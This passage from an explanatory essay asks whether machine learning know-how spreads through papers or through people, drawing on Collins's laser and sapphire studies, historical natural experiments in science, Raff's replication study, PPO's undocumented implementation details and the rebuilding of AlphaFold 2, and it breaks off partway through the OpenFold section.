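# Does machine learning know-how travel through papers or through people?

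## Papers, people and other routes for know-how

Machine learning researchers publish many of their methods, often with the code, but a paper seldom contains everything another group needs to build the same system. Know-how is everything a group must know to make a method work, whether or not anyone has written it down, and the part that papers leave out has to travel some other way. How it travels affects how far AI systems can take over AI research, since a software agent can read papers and code but has no former colleagues at other labs to ask. It also affects how quickly a capability built by one leading company appears at its rivals.

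The problem is older than machine learning. In the early 1970s, a group of British physicists built what they thought was an exact copy of a gas laser that worked in another laboratory. The copy did not work, and they gave up without finding out why. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) records the episode in a study of how physicists learned to build this type of laser. Similarly, a machine learning group can program a published method, train a model, get a worse score than the paper reports, and be unable to tell which missing setting or habit is to blame. The remedy depends on whether the original group could have put the missing information into words.

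### Tacit knowledge and unpublished detail

The idea of knowledge that can't be put into words comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) wrote, "There are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to explain how, and may ride well even if her theory of it is wrong. A medical student can memorise a disease's symptoms from a textbook but fail to recognise it in a patient until she has practised at the bedside under a teacher. On Polanyi's account, a skilled person relies on many small details while attending to the whole they form, and turning full attention to the details ruins the performance. An observer can sometimes identify these details afterwards, as motion studies do for muscular skills, but the learner still has to find the knack of combining them.

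Polanyi applied this idea to industry as well as to cycling and medicine. Beira (2026), in *Michael Polanyi and Technology*, notes that Polanyi co-owned several patents and had worked on industrial problems, and quotes him as saying that efficiency and quality in the cloth and steel industries depend partly on "unspecifiable know-how".

Tacit knowledge is know-how that its holders have not written down or cannot fully put into words. Unpublished detail is know-how that they could write down but left out of the paper, by choice or for lack of space. A longer appendix or a frank email is enough to pass on unpublished detail, but tacit knowledge usually needs contact between expert and learner, with one watching the other work.

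In practice the two arrive mixed together. Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, lists five kinds of knowledge that a laboratory visit can pass on. Only "concealed knowledge", the tricks that a scientist keeps back or a journal has no room for, is unpublished detail. The other four would remain even if the expert were perfectly candid and had unlimited pages:

- The expert and the learner concentrate on different variables, so the expert never mentions the one that matters and the learner never asks.
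- Some things have to be shown or pointed at.
- The expert does something important without realising that it is important.
- Some abilities, such as forming acceptable sentences in one's own language, nobody knows how to spell out.

The line between tacit knowledge and unpublished detail also changes over time. Collins notes that as a field comes to understand its own methods, people can state what they once did without noticing, and they can package a difficult procedure in a "turnkey" form that doesn't require the user to have the skill. Released code does much of this for machine learning, because a program that runs has to contain every setting it uses, including those its programmers never thought worth mentioning.

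### Building a laser from the literature

Collins followed the TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric pressure") laser, which works with carbon dioxide at ordinary air pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, first operated one early in 1968 but kept it classified until announcing it early in 1970. Nobody else had got a gas laser to run above about half an atmosphere. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at these laboratories, and later at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had come to Britain. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, so money was not much of an obstacle. It was also clear who had succeeded, because a working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke, as Collins recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021).

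Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. Collins mapped twelve links through which the know-how had moved, and in four of them a person went to work at the source for some time, for instance on a fellowship or student placement. Knowing someone who only had the information did not help. Respondents twice described failing to learn from a person who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser. Visits to successful builders also often failed at first, and led to more visits and calls.

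Part of the trouble was that some scientists concealed what they knew. A member of Origin told Collins that a published article always proves you have done the thing but is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Another scientist would answer visitors' questions but volunteer nothing.

The rest was left out because the source laboratories didn't know it mattered. The clearest example, which Collins explained to Physics Today, is the length of the lead from the capacitor to the laser's top electrode. Anyone working from the circuit diagram naturally stood the big, heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead too long, and its inductance too high, for the laser to work. People who had been to a successful laboratory copied its metal frame, which held the capacitor close to the electrode, without understanding that it worked by keeping the lead short.

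Written information could even make things worse. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very exactly, which one laboratory found impossible. Another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that cooperation among the British laboratories would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 on this problem, but they saw one another as competitors.

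This is good evidence that the papers of the day were insufficient. It is weaker evidence that the missing knowledge was deeply tacit, because "keep that lead short" fits in a sentence once somebody knows it. By 1974 one article gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, and an American university group had set out to build from it after telephoning its authors to check the tolerances. Collins does not claim that building from the literature is impossible, and allows that a laboratory might reinvent the device without reading anything. A British defence laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind Origin with a more elaborate version. The sample is also small, and Collins picked a new, experimental field because tacit knowledge would be easy to see there. The 2021 interview gives a stronger version of the finding, that nobody succeeded without having spent time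 in a laboratory with a working laser. The original study counts telephone calls as well as visits, and that milder version is the one to rely on.

Collins's later case shows in more detail what a visit adds. A team at Moscow State University had reported for about twenty years that vibrations in sapphire crystals die away extremely slowly, with a quality factor, or Q, of up to 400 million. Until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had measured a Q above about 50 million, and some Western physicists doubted the claim. Members of a Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Moscow physicist then worked in Glasgow for a week, but the group still didn't measure a high Q. The physicist returned the next summer, and after another week of work the group measured a Q above 100 million. A Glasgow member soon repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

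Collins could say fairly exactly what know-how had passed between the visitor and the Glasgow physicists. The visitor hung the crystal on a very short thread and made his trial runs in a poorer vacuum, which halved the pumping time. He also kept making tiny changes to the set-up for days after the Glasgow physicists would have accepted the result. An article could have described the thread and the vacuum. One publication did print a diagram with a short thread, but a reader could easily assume it was only schematic. It is harder to explain in a methods section how long to persist before believing a result.

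### When journals stopped and scientists left

A handful of laboratories cannot show how much know-how each route carries in general, so economists have studied two political events that cut some scientists off from papers or from people for reasons that had little to do with their own research.

In 1914 the First World War divided scientists into an Allied camp and a Central camp led by Germany, and Allied scientists then boycotted their Central colleagues until 1926. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) uses entry stamps from Harvard's library to measure how long journals took to arrive. A German chemistry journal that had reached Harvard about 26 days after publication took about 500 days in 1917, and still about 100 in the early 1920s. Relative to citations of work from home, the share of citations going to recent research from the enemy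 camp fell by about 85%. Citations to enemy research from before the war did not fall disproportionately, so it is more likely that scientists had not seen the new work than that they refused to credit it.

Iaria and colleagues measured the damage by comparing fields that had relied on different sources of research before the war. Biochemists in the United States had relied on frontier research from the other camp, while American biologists had relied on frontier research from home. After 1914, the biochemists published about 30% fewer papers relative to the biologists. Scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research, ranked by citations, lost at least twice as much as those who had relied on the top 3% or 5%.

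This does not measure the value of papers alone, because the war stopped most meetings as well. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914 but only seven between 1915 and 1918, so lost conversation could be a good part of the explanation. Lost migration can hardly explain it, since only about 1% of scientists had moved between the two camps in the fourteen years before the war.

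The second rupture removed people but left the papers. A law of April 1933 expelled Jewish and "politically unreliable" scholars from German universities, which within two years lost between 13% and 18% of their physicists, chemists and mathematicians. In *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger (2009) tracked the scientists who stayed, at all 33 German universities, from 1925 to 1938. Those who lost department colleagues published no less than scientists in departments that lost no one, even when the lost colleagues shared their specialism. Losing a co-author of average quality did cut a scientist's productivity, by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry, but only if the two had written together in the previous four years.

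Doctoral students suffered more. Some mathematics departments, including Göttingen, lost more than half their staff while others lost nobody, and Waldinger (2010), in *Quality matters*, compared their students' outcomes. He found that a one-standard-deviation increase in faculty quality, measured by citations, raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points and the chance of later becoming a full professor by 10 points. It also raised the student's lifetime citations by 6.3, compared with an average of about 11.

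*German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) examines the exiles' effect on invention in the country that received them. Of 535 chemistry professors and lecturers in Germany and Austria, 93 lost their posts and 26 became professionally active in the United States. The study compares 60 classes of American patents in which the émigrés were active with 106 in which only other German chemists were. Patenting by US inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' classes relative to the others. The émigrés might have chosen fields that were already about to grow, so Moser and colleagues also estimated the effect from the fields in which the dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, and got 71%. The estimate drops noticeably once they allow for existing trends in patenting, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

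The comparison is telling because German chemists held US patents in both groups of classes, and a patent has to disclose the invention. American inventors could read about the German work in both groups, but in only one group had some of the chemists moved to the United States.

Students, newcomers and close collaborators learned from the experts, but merely sharing a building with them did little. This explains much of the apparent disagreement between these studies, which found that eminent colleagues made no difference in German departments and a large one in American industry. The American increase came from inventors who were new to the émigrés' fields. Established inventors became no more productive, which fits Waldinger's null result for established scientists in the same department. Learning could also be slow, as the émigrés' co-inventors became active in these fields mostly after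 1940.

Moser and colleagues cite conflicting work by the economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran, who found that American mathematicians published less after Soviet mathematicians arrived, possibly because both were competing for the same journal space. And despite the null result for colleagues, the German departments' output fell and stayed low because they hired weaker replacements.

None of these figures shows whether papers or people carry more know-how. The 30% and the 13% measure different losses, and both concern the output of new research, whereas a lab trying to catch up with a rival wants to reproduce one particular thing it knows exists.

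### Routes into a machine learning lab

Reproducing a language model means reproducing the result of two stages of training. The model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. In pretraining, developers run it over an enormous body of text and code and adjust the parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment. Most of its general knowledge comes from this stage, which takes a great deal of compute (computing power) for a large model. In post-training, they adjust the same model further, using example answers, ratings of its replies and problems whose solutions a computer can check, until it follows instructions and works through tasks reliably. Developers need know-how for both stages, including which text to keep, how to stop a long run from going wrong and which problems to train on.

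That know-how can reach another group by five routes.

- Papers and technical reports. To replicate a method is to rebuild it without its authors' code and test whether the result comes out, and this is the fairest trial of what a paper conveys.
- Code, usually together with data and trained parameters; the three are a paper's artifacts. A group that reruns released code checks the reported result, but may learn little about why the method works.
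- People who change jobs, and also visits and calls of the kind that the laser builders lived on. Some algorithmic insights, the techniques that make AI systems better or cheaper, are short enough to leave the building in somebody's memory.
- The outputs of a rival's model, on which a group can train its own, a practice called distillation. The physicists had no equivalent, since a laser's beam is no help in building another laser.
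- The bare news that something works.

News that something works affects how long people are willing to keep trying, even though it seems to convey the least of the five routes. A physicist told Collins that helium-neon lasers take so much patience to line up that nobody would believe in them without knowing that they work, but that "once you know it will go you can do it."

### Time to match

The time to match is the time from the first public sign of a capability until another group has one of about the same strength. It is the sum of three parts:

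time to match = learning that it can be done + recovering the missing details + running the training

The last term for the laser is the time to build the device, and Collins's dates allow a rough split of the delay. Most British physicists heard the news from a note in *New Scientist* on 22 January 1970, almost as soon as it was public. The first journal article followed in June. Eighteen months after the news, some of the seven laboratories were still building. But anyone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days, and the more complex one took perhaps several weeks. Nearly all the delay therefore went on the details, or on funding and other work, and Collins's dates don't show how much went on each.

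The sapphire case is different. Learning that something can be done includes believing it, and although the Moscow result had been public for two decades, the Glasgow group was sure of it only after spending a few days in Moscow in 1998. The group then needed about a year to recover the details.

In machine learning the training term can be large, and know-how can't reduce it to zero because the computation still has to run. Training also adds to the details term. A physicist who suspected that the laser's lead was too long could shorten it and fire the laser again, but a group that suspects one setting of a large model is wrong may have to pay for another training run to check. Smaller test runs can settle some of these questions cheaply.

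The definition excludes any head start from before the announcement, such as the two years Origin had its laser running before the outside world heard of it.

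## Rebuilding published papers by hand

Between 2012 and 2017, Edward Raff, a researcher at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, tried to program the methods in 255 machine learning papers without looking at their authors' code. He succeeded with 162, or 63.5%. Most of the attempts were for JSAT, a software library he was writing, and he kept notes so that he could return to the relevant paper when he found a bug. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) used these notes to examine which features of a paper were associated with success.

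The papers appeared between 1984 and 2017, and Raff did the work before AI models could write research code. His figures are therefore historical and show how much a paper conveyed to one skilled reader with ordinary software libraries.

### What one programmer could rebuild

Raff wrote all the code himself apart from the standard libraries. If he had seen the authors' code before succeeding, he dropped the paper from the study. He also left out papers by co-workers, close friends and advisers, since he might have known enough about their habits to fill gaps in their papers. A paper counted as replicated if he could confirm at least 75% of its claims with his own code. He was lenient about speed. If a paper reported a method 700 times faster than its rival, 300 times was good enough, because such ratios depend heavily on small efficiencies in either program. As a last resort, he accepted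 numbers within 10% of the published ones.

He recorded 26 features of each paper, and ten of them had a statistically significant relationship with success. These are his counts for some of the features, including one, the release of code, that turned out not to matter:

| Feature of the paper | Papers replicated |
|---|---|
| Raff needed one reading | 45 of 45 (100%) |
| Two or three readings | 70 of 78 (90%) |
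| Four or five readings | 33 of 57 (58%) |
| Six or more readings | 14 of 75 (19%) |
| Hyperparameters given | 138 of 192 (72%) |
| Hyperparameters not given | 21 of 55 (38%) |
| Mainly empirical | 66 of 80 (83%) |
| Mainly theoretical | 31 of 84 (37%) |
| Needs a computer cluster | 0 of 10 |
| Authors released code | 92 of 136 (68%) |
| Authors released no code | 70 of 119 (59%) |

The strongest predictor among the paper's own features was readability, which Raff measured by how many readings he needed before he felt he had programmed the whole method. This is partly circular, because a missing step is a reason to reread. Hyperparameters are clearer evidence, because a paper either gives them or doesn't. They are the settings that researchers choose before training starts, such as the size of each learning step. Raff was also more likely to replicate papers with more tables, perhaps because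 a table gives exact numbers to aim for, and less likely to replicate papers with many equations. He had access to a cluster but replicated none of the ten papers that needed one, and ten is too few to show why.

The year of publication, the venue, the number of proofs, the presence of an appendix and the release of code made no significant difference. Raff had not read the released code, so authors who share their code apparently write papers that are no more or less complete than others.

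Raff also emailed authors with questions about 50 papers. He replicated 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, and one of the 24 whose authors did not. Since emailed answers were enough, most of what those 22 papers left out was probably detail that could be written down.

The gap may overstate how much the replies helped, though. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report on a programme at the NeurIPS conference, points out that authors who knew their results would hold up may have been more willing to help. Large replication projects in other disciplines saw no similar improvement when the original authors took part. Raff adds that a reply may simply have motivated him to keep trying. Excluding the 22 successes that followed a reply, he rebuilt 140 of the 255 papers, or 55%, with no help from their authors.

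Raff (2020), in *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis*, later studied how long these reproductions took, using start and finish dates he recovered for 90 of the 162 successes. The median was 53.5 days and the mean 218.8, because a few papers took years. The longest effort in the original study took four and a half years. These are calendar days that include long interruptions, so they are a poor measure of hours worked. Raff analysed them with a method from medical statistics that treats a failed attempt as unfinished rather than impossible. On his estimate, excellent readability cut the time by a factor of about 4.5 and low readability lengthened it by a factor of 3.7. Longer papers also took less time, up to about 35 pages, which fits his suspicion that page limits lead authors to leave out details a replicator needs. The time needed has risen since 2005, but the success rate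 has not changed.

All of these results come from one person's work. Raff replicated 27 of 28 deep learning papers but none of the six on Bayesian methods, and he says he is not an expert in every topic he tried. Many of the methods he wanted for JSAT were already widely used and had lecture notes he could consult, which probably raised his success rate. Another programmer might get quite different numbers, but few have tried. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) describes this kind of replication as "highly understudied", probably because writing everything from scratch is laborious.

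### PPO: the formula and the code

Raff kept the papers anonymous and did not record which details were missing. The best-documented example of such omissions is the algorithm proximal policy optimization (PPO).

PPO is a method of reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. The program's policy is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. After a batch of trials, training adjusts the network so that actions that worked well become more likely. Too large an adjustment can wreck the policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, therefore proposed adjusting the network to maximise this quantity:

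L(θ) = average over t of min[ rₜ(θ) · Aₜ , clip(rₜ(θ), 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aₜ ]

- θ stands for the network's parameters, and t numbers the steps in the recorded trials.
- rₜ(θ) is the probability that the adjusted policy gives to the action taken at step t, divided by the probability that the old policy gave it. It equals 1 if nothing has changed.
- Aₜ, the advantage, is an estimate of how much better that action turned out than the policy's average in the same situation.
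- clip(…) replaces any ratio below 1 − ε with 1 − ε, and any ratio above 1 + ε with 1 + ε. A typical ε is 0.2.

Suppose an action that had a probability of 10% turned out better than expected. Raising its probability to 12% increases L, but there is no incentive to raise it further because L stops increasing. When an adjustment has gone the wrong way, for instance by making a good action less likely, the minimum ensures that L includes the whole loss.

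Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI tested the formula on seven simulated robotics tasks. It averaged 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2 and −0.39 without clipping, on a scale where 0 is a policy that acts at random and 1 is the best result. They wrote that PPO needs "only few lines of code change" to a basic method. A reader would naturally conclude that the clipping makes PPO work.

OpenAI released its code in the same month as the paper. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, went through this code and listed nine choices that the paper omits or barely describes. One of the nine, the type of activation function, is in fact in the paper's main text, and another, a learning rate that shrinks during training, is in an appendix table for Atari games. The other seven appear nowhere in the paper:

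- dividing the rewards by a running measure of their spread
- cutting off extreme rewards
- rescaling the observations to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1
- cutting off extreme observations
- drawing the network's starting weights from a particular scheme, with a different scale for each layer
- limiting how far a second network, which predicts future rewards, can move in one update
- shrinking the computed adjustment whenever its overall size exceeds 0.5

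To find out how much these choices matter, Engstrom and colleagues compared PPO with its predecessor TRPO (trust region policy optimization), which limits each adjustment with an explicit constraint and needs more computation. They trained both methods with and without the code-level choices, at least 80 times for each combination. These are the average rewards on three simulated bodies learning to move:

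| Method | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, plain | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |
| PPO, plain | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
| TRPO with code-level choices | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |
| PPO with code-level choices | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |

The full version of PPO beats plain TRPO by 501 points on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. Switching only the formula lowers the score by 56 points on Walker2d and raises it by 99 on Hopper and 88 on Humanoid. Adding the code-level choices to PPO then accounts for all of the gain on Walker2d, about four-fifths on Hopper and three-fifths on Humanoid. The exact shares depend on which change one makes first, and on Humanoid, TRPO's formula with the code-level choices scores highest.

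Engstrom and colleagues also removed the clipping and kept the code-level choices. This unclipped version beat plain PPO on all three tasks and roughly matched full PPO on two, but it fell clearly short of full PPO on Walker2d. It had an advantage, because Engstrom and colleagues searched for the combination of choices that suited it best. So clipping, the PPO paper's main idea, may still be worth having, but it was not the main source of the paper's results.

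Five years after the original paper, *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) gave a fuller list. It has 13 details that apply everywhere, nine for Atari games, nine for robotics and six for special cases. Some are tiny, such as a constant in the optimizer (the routine that adjusts the parameters) that is set to 0.00001 instead of one of the usual defaults. The constant appears in neither the paper nor the code's adjustable settings. Another line of code divides pixel values by 255, and without it the first update goes wildly wrong. Another piece of code presses the fire button in Atari games that stay frozen until the player fires. The post's writers found no published source for this step, and report that apparently nobody at OpenAI or its rival DeepMind knew where it came from.

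Not all of these details help. Engstrom and colleagues found no benefit from limiting the reward predictor, and a later study cited in the ICLR Blog Track post found that it can hurt. Someone replicating a paper from the code alone cannot tell which lines matter and has to copy them all, much as the British laser builders copied a metal frame without knowing what it was for.

OpenAI's official code also kept changing. On the Atari game Breakout, the original paper reports a score of about 275. The October 2018 version of the code scored 114, and the last version, from January 2020, scored 409. Public libraries that closely follow the last version now report similar results, so a student can get a good PPO implementation by installing one of them. The code was public from July 2017, but other researchers took years to work out and write down why it performed as it did.

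Much the same happened in language-model training, where developers have used PPO to adjust a model according to human ratings of its replies. In *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Liu and Von Werra (2024) examined the code OpenAI released with its first paper on this technique, from 2019, and again found important details that people often overlook. Researchers still start from the PPO formula. For example, *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes removing the clipping from it.

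### Random seeds and codebases

Even someone who has every detail may get a different score. Training starts from random numbers, which a program generates from a "seed", and in reinforcement learning the choice of seed can change the result a great deal. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained TRPO ten times on a simulated running task with identical settings and different seeds. When they split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group, the two learning curves looked like those of different algorithms, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0016). Ten runs can be split in half in 126 ways, so one striking split is weaker evidence than such a low p-value would normally be. Still, it shows that an average of five runs can mislead, and *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) notes that none of the deep reinforcement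 learning papers Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used more than five. The PPO paper used three for each task.

Different implementations of the same published method could produce very different scores. Henderson and colleagues ran three public implementations of TRPO with the same network size. Their average scores were 2674, 1303 and 2828 on Hopper, and 1939, 834 and 205 on the running task. Changing a single setting could have just as large an effect. PPO scored 2790 on Hopper with a small policy network and 61 with a larger one that other researchers commonly used.

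A replicator may therefore get half the published score even when the paper leaves out no details. The replicator may have drawn unlucky random seeds, or the original authors lucky ones.

### Three reasons for failure

When repeated attempts to replicate a paper never succeed, the paper may lack a necessary detail, the replicator may have made a mistake, or the original result may have been wrong. Only a missing detail is evidence about how know-how travels.

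Raff mostly blames the papers. He recalls ambiguous notation, omitted steps, missing hyperparameters, and formulas whose derivatives he had to work out. He rarely suspected that a result was false. But he is relying on memory, since he did not record the reasons for the failures at the time, and replicators may be slow to suspect themselves. When Raff derived a formula that a paper had omitted and his results didn't match, the mismatch would have looked the same whether the omission or a mistake in his algebra had caused it.

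Careful people make mistakes too. Engstrom et al. thank a colleague for finding a bug in their first versions of PPO and TRPO. The ICLR Blog Track post lists some common errors, such as drawing training examples at random in a way that leaves some unused.

A result can be unsound because the authors compared their method with a weak baseline, a rival method that they had not tuned properly. Raff cites a study of 18 papers on neural networks that recommend products or films. Its authors could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort, and better-tuned baselines beat six of the seven. The results of those six could be reproduced, but the papers contained little know-how worth passing on. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) collects other cases, including Doc2Vec, a method for representing documents as lists of numbers. The Doc2Vec paper has nearly 14,000 citations, although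 one of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible.

Data leakage, another source of unsound results, occurs when information from the test reaches the model during training and inflates its score. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, mention researchers who train on the test data or use test scores to decide when to stop training. Someone who follows the published method faithfully, without the leak, will get a lower score and may look for a trick that doesn't exist.

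Rerunning the original code helps separate these cases. If the code gives the published number and a careful rebuild does not, the paper probably omits something or the rebuild contains an error, though a leak in the code could have the same effect. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024), the replicators confirmed six of the seven studies that shared both code and data. *CORE-Bench* (2024) counts ten of 28 attempts from a 2022 replication challenge as only partial successes, although code and data were fully available. If results can fail to reproduce even then, missing details probably do not explain all 93 of Raff's failures.

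### What conferences ask for and what authors release

Most machine learning papers appear at conferences, so conferences set the rules. In 2019 NeurIPS, one of the largest, introduced a checklist on which authors state whether their paper contains the information a replicator needs. It also ran a challenge that invited outsiders to test accepted papers. Hicsonmez and colleagues count 173 papers in the challenge, out of 1,427 accepted. Many other major conferences have since added checkboxes about code, but the large ones generally encourage authors to release it rather than require it.

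*A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility* (2022) argues that this emphasis on code is a mistake. If a result can be reproduced only with the original code, nobody yet understands why the method works, and having the code may even delay that understanding. The case of PPO partly supports this view, but Engstrom and colleagues could identify the choices missing from the paper only because the code was public.

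In 2020, NeurIPS issued a guide asking authors to include instructions, a licence and a list of required software with their code. In *Position*, Wolter and Veeramacheneni (2025) checked the code repositories behind recent conference papers for these files. At ICML, another large conference, 95% of the 2024 repositories had a file of instructions, about half had a licence, and only 39.2% had one of the two standard files that list required software. Few had automated tests. Software lists became somewhat more common around the time the guide appeared, but in 2024 NeurIPS papers were no more likely to have one than papers at conferences without the guide. They checked the repositories as they stood in 2025, so some may have changed since publication.

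In 2026 NeurIPS made the replication challenge an official track. The *Call for Reproducibility Papers* invites confirmations as well as failures, and covers work from 2025 onwards. Even in this track, sharing code is only "strongly recommended". Schaeffer and colleagues want a separate track for refutations because conferences, unlike journals, have no regular way to correct or withdraw papers that turn out to be wrong.

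Authors have begun to release less of their code and trained parameters. Hicsonmez and colleagues examined papers from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. The share with public code had grown for several years, but it fell at all five conferences in 2025, and at two of them the decline began in 2023. The share with trained parameters also fell, though less sharply. Most authors still release something. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents can reproduce papers. They found code and data for about 77% of the NeurIPS 2025 papers they could classify, and the best agents did much worse where code was missing.

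Papers with code receive on average more than twice as many citations as papers without it, which gives authors some reason to share their code, although better or more popular work may simply be more likely to come with code. Companies have a reason to withhold code, because this makes their work harder for competitors to reproduce. Hicsonmez and colleagues doubt that companies can gain much this way and still publish a useful paper. If the paper contains enough for a competitor to rebuild the method, withholding the code delays the competitor only a little, and if it doesn't, the paper has little scientific value.

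## AlphaFold and the groups that rebuilt it

DeepMind, Google's AI research company, has disclosed its models for predicting protein structures in three ways. It presented AlphaFold 2 in a short conference talk in late 2020. In July 2021 it published a full paper, with code for running the model but not for training it. In May 2024 it published a paper on AlphaFold 3 without any code. Outsiders tried to rebuild the model each time, and comparing their attempts can help show what a talk, a paper and released code each convey.

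A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and working out that shape in a laboratory can take years. In a contest held every two years, CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), research groups predict shapes that experimenters have not yet published. Anyone trying to match AlphaFold could train on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of known structures, and check their predictions against the experimental shapes from the contest.

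### RoseTTAFold, built from a talk

At the 14th CASP, in 2020, AlphaFold 2 had the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist, had not expected such accuracy before the end of the decade. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), he complained that DeepMind's presentation at the December conference "barely resembled a methods talk". Two years earlier, DeepMind had explained the first AlphaFold in two talks and a poster session, and many groups could reproduce its results right away.

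The talk did reveal the outline of the design. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list five features that DeepMind described:

- Aligned sequences. The network reads the sequences of related proteins, lined up position by position, instead of statistics computed from them. Two positions that tend to mutate together are often close together in the folded protein.
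- Attention. The network learns which positions to compare, even if they are far apart in the chain.
- Two tracks. One part of the network works on the sequences and another on a table of distances between amino acids, and they repeatedly exchange information.
- An equivariant structure module. The last part of the network adjusts the atoms' coordinates directly. "Equivariant" means that if the input structure is rotated, the output rotates with it, so the network doesn't have to learn every orientation separately.
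- End-to-end prediction. Errors in the final coordinates adjust every parameter in the network, all the way back to the input.

According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), outsiders did not know the exact architecture, the loss functions (the formulas that score a network's errors during training) or DeepMind's training tricks.

Minkyung Baek was a postdoctoral researcher in David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, which had come second in the contest. With no published method to follow, she and her colleagues tried many ways to pass information between the parts of a network. Their first good version had two tracks and performed considerably better than the laboratory's existing method. They then went beyond DeepMind's outline and added a third track for three-dimensional coordinates, which exchanges information with the other two throughout. This network,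 RoseTTAFold, performed best of those they tested.

By 15 May 2021, about five and a half months after the talk, RoseTTAFold was competing in CAMEO, which continuously tests prediction servers on new structures. Over the next five weeks it beat every other server on 69 medium and hard targets. DeepMind had not yet released AlphaFold 2. The papers on both models came out on 15 July 2021.

RoseTTAFold did not fully match AlphaFold 2. Its average TM-score on the CASP14 proteins was 80.3, against 90.2 for AlphaFold 2, as read off a chart by Epoch AI. The TM-score measures how closely the predicted and true shapes overlap, and 100 is a perfect match. DeepMind made its predictions before anyone outside the experimental groups knew the true shapes, whereas Baek and colleagues ran their test afterwards. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold took 1.4 × 10²¹ operations to train and AlphaFold 2 about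 3 × 10²¹. The first figure assumes 64 processors ran for four weeks at 30% of their top speed, so the ratio is rough.

Baek and colleagues suggested several reasons for the gap. Memory limits had kept their model small, DeepMind's architecture or loss functions might be better, and DeepMind had used far more computation for each prediction. The extra computation probably explains little of the gap. AlQuraishi, who had reviewed DeepMind's paper before publication, wrote in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (2021) that the added computation seemed to have brought only marginal gains.

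A training trick called recycling may explain more. AlphaFold 2 feeds its predicted structure back in as an input up to three times, and because DeepMind trained it this way, it learned to correct its own predictions. Baek and colleagues also tried feeding predictions back in, but only after training their network. Some of the resulting structures were better, but the group couldn't reliably tell which.

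The outline also misled people. DeepMind had called one component an "SE(3)-equivariant Transformer", the name of a method other researchers had recently published. AlQuraishi and others guessed that AlphaFold 2 used something similar, but its component worked quite differently. DeepMind's tests showed that removing the component hardly changed the accuracy, as long as recycling stayed. Outsiders had been concentrating on a part that mattered less than they thought, as the laser builders had with their electrode equations.

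After reading the full paper, AlQuraishi thought academic researchers would have needed at least five or six years to reach AlphaFold 2 by themselves. This is a loose guess, since he had earlier told a friend ten years and the friend had said two. But even two years is about four times as long as Baek and her colleagues took to get most of the way, so the talk probably saved a great deal of time for a group that could use it.

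### OpenFold and the missing training code

DeepMind's July 2021 release let anyone predict structures with AlphaFold 2, but nobody outside the company could train a new version because the release lacked the training code and the aligned sequences DeepMind had used. AlQuraishi, at Columbia University, and a large group of collaborators rebuilt both. *OpenFold* (Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, 2024) describes the work. The preprint came out in November 2022, 16 months after DeepMind's paper.

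OpenFold's developers could use the released model to check their architecture. OpenFold can run with DeepMind's trained parameters in place of its own, and its predictions would differ from AlphaFold's if any important calculation differed. The developers had no such check for the training procedure, where three problems came up.

AlphaFold 2 learns from known protein structures and from structures that an earlier version of the model predicted for other proteins. DeepMind reported using 355,993 sets of aligned sequences for the predicted structures. When Ahdritz and colleagues rebuilt the model, they started from the same database but got 270,262, about a quarter fewer. They suspect that they misread the first filtering step, which DeepMind's paper describes ambiguously.

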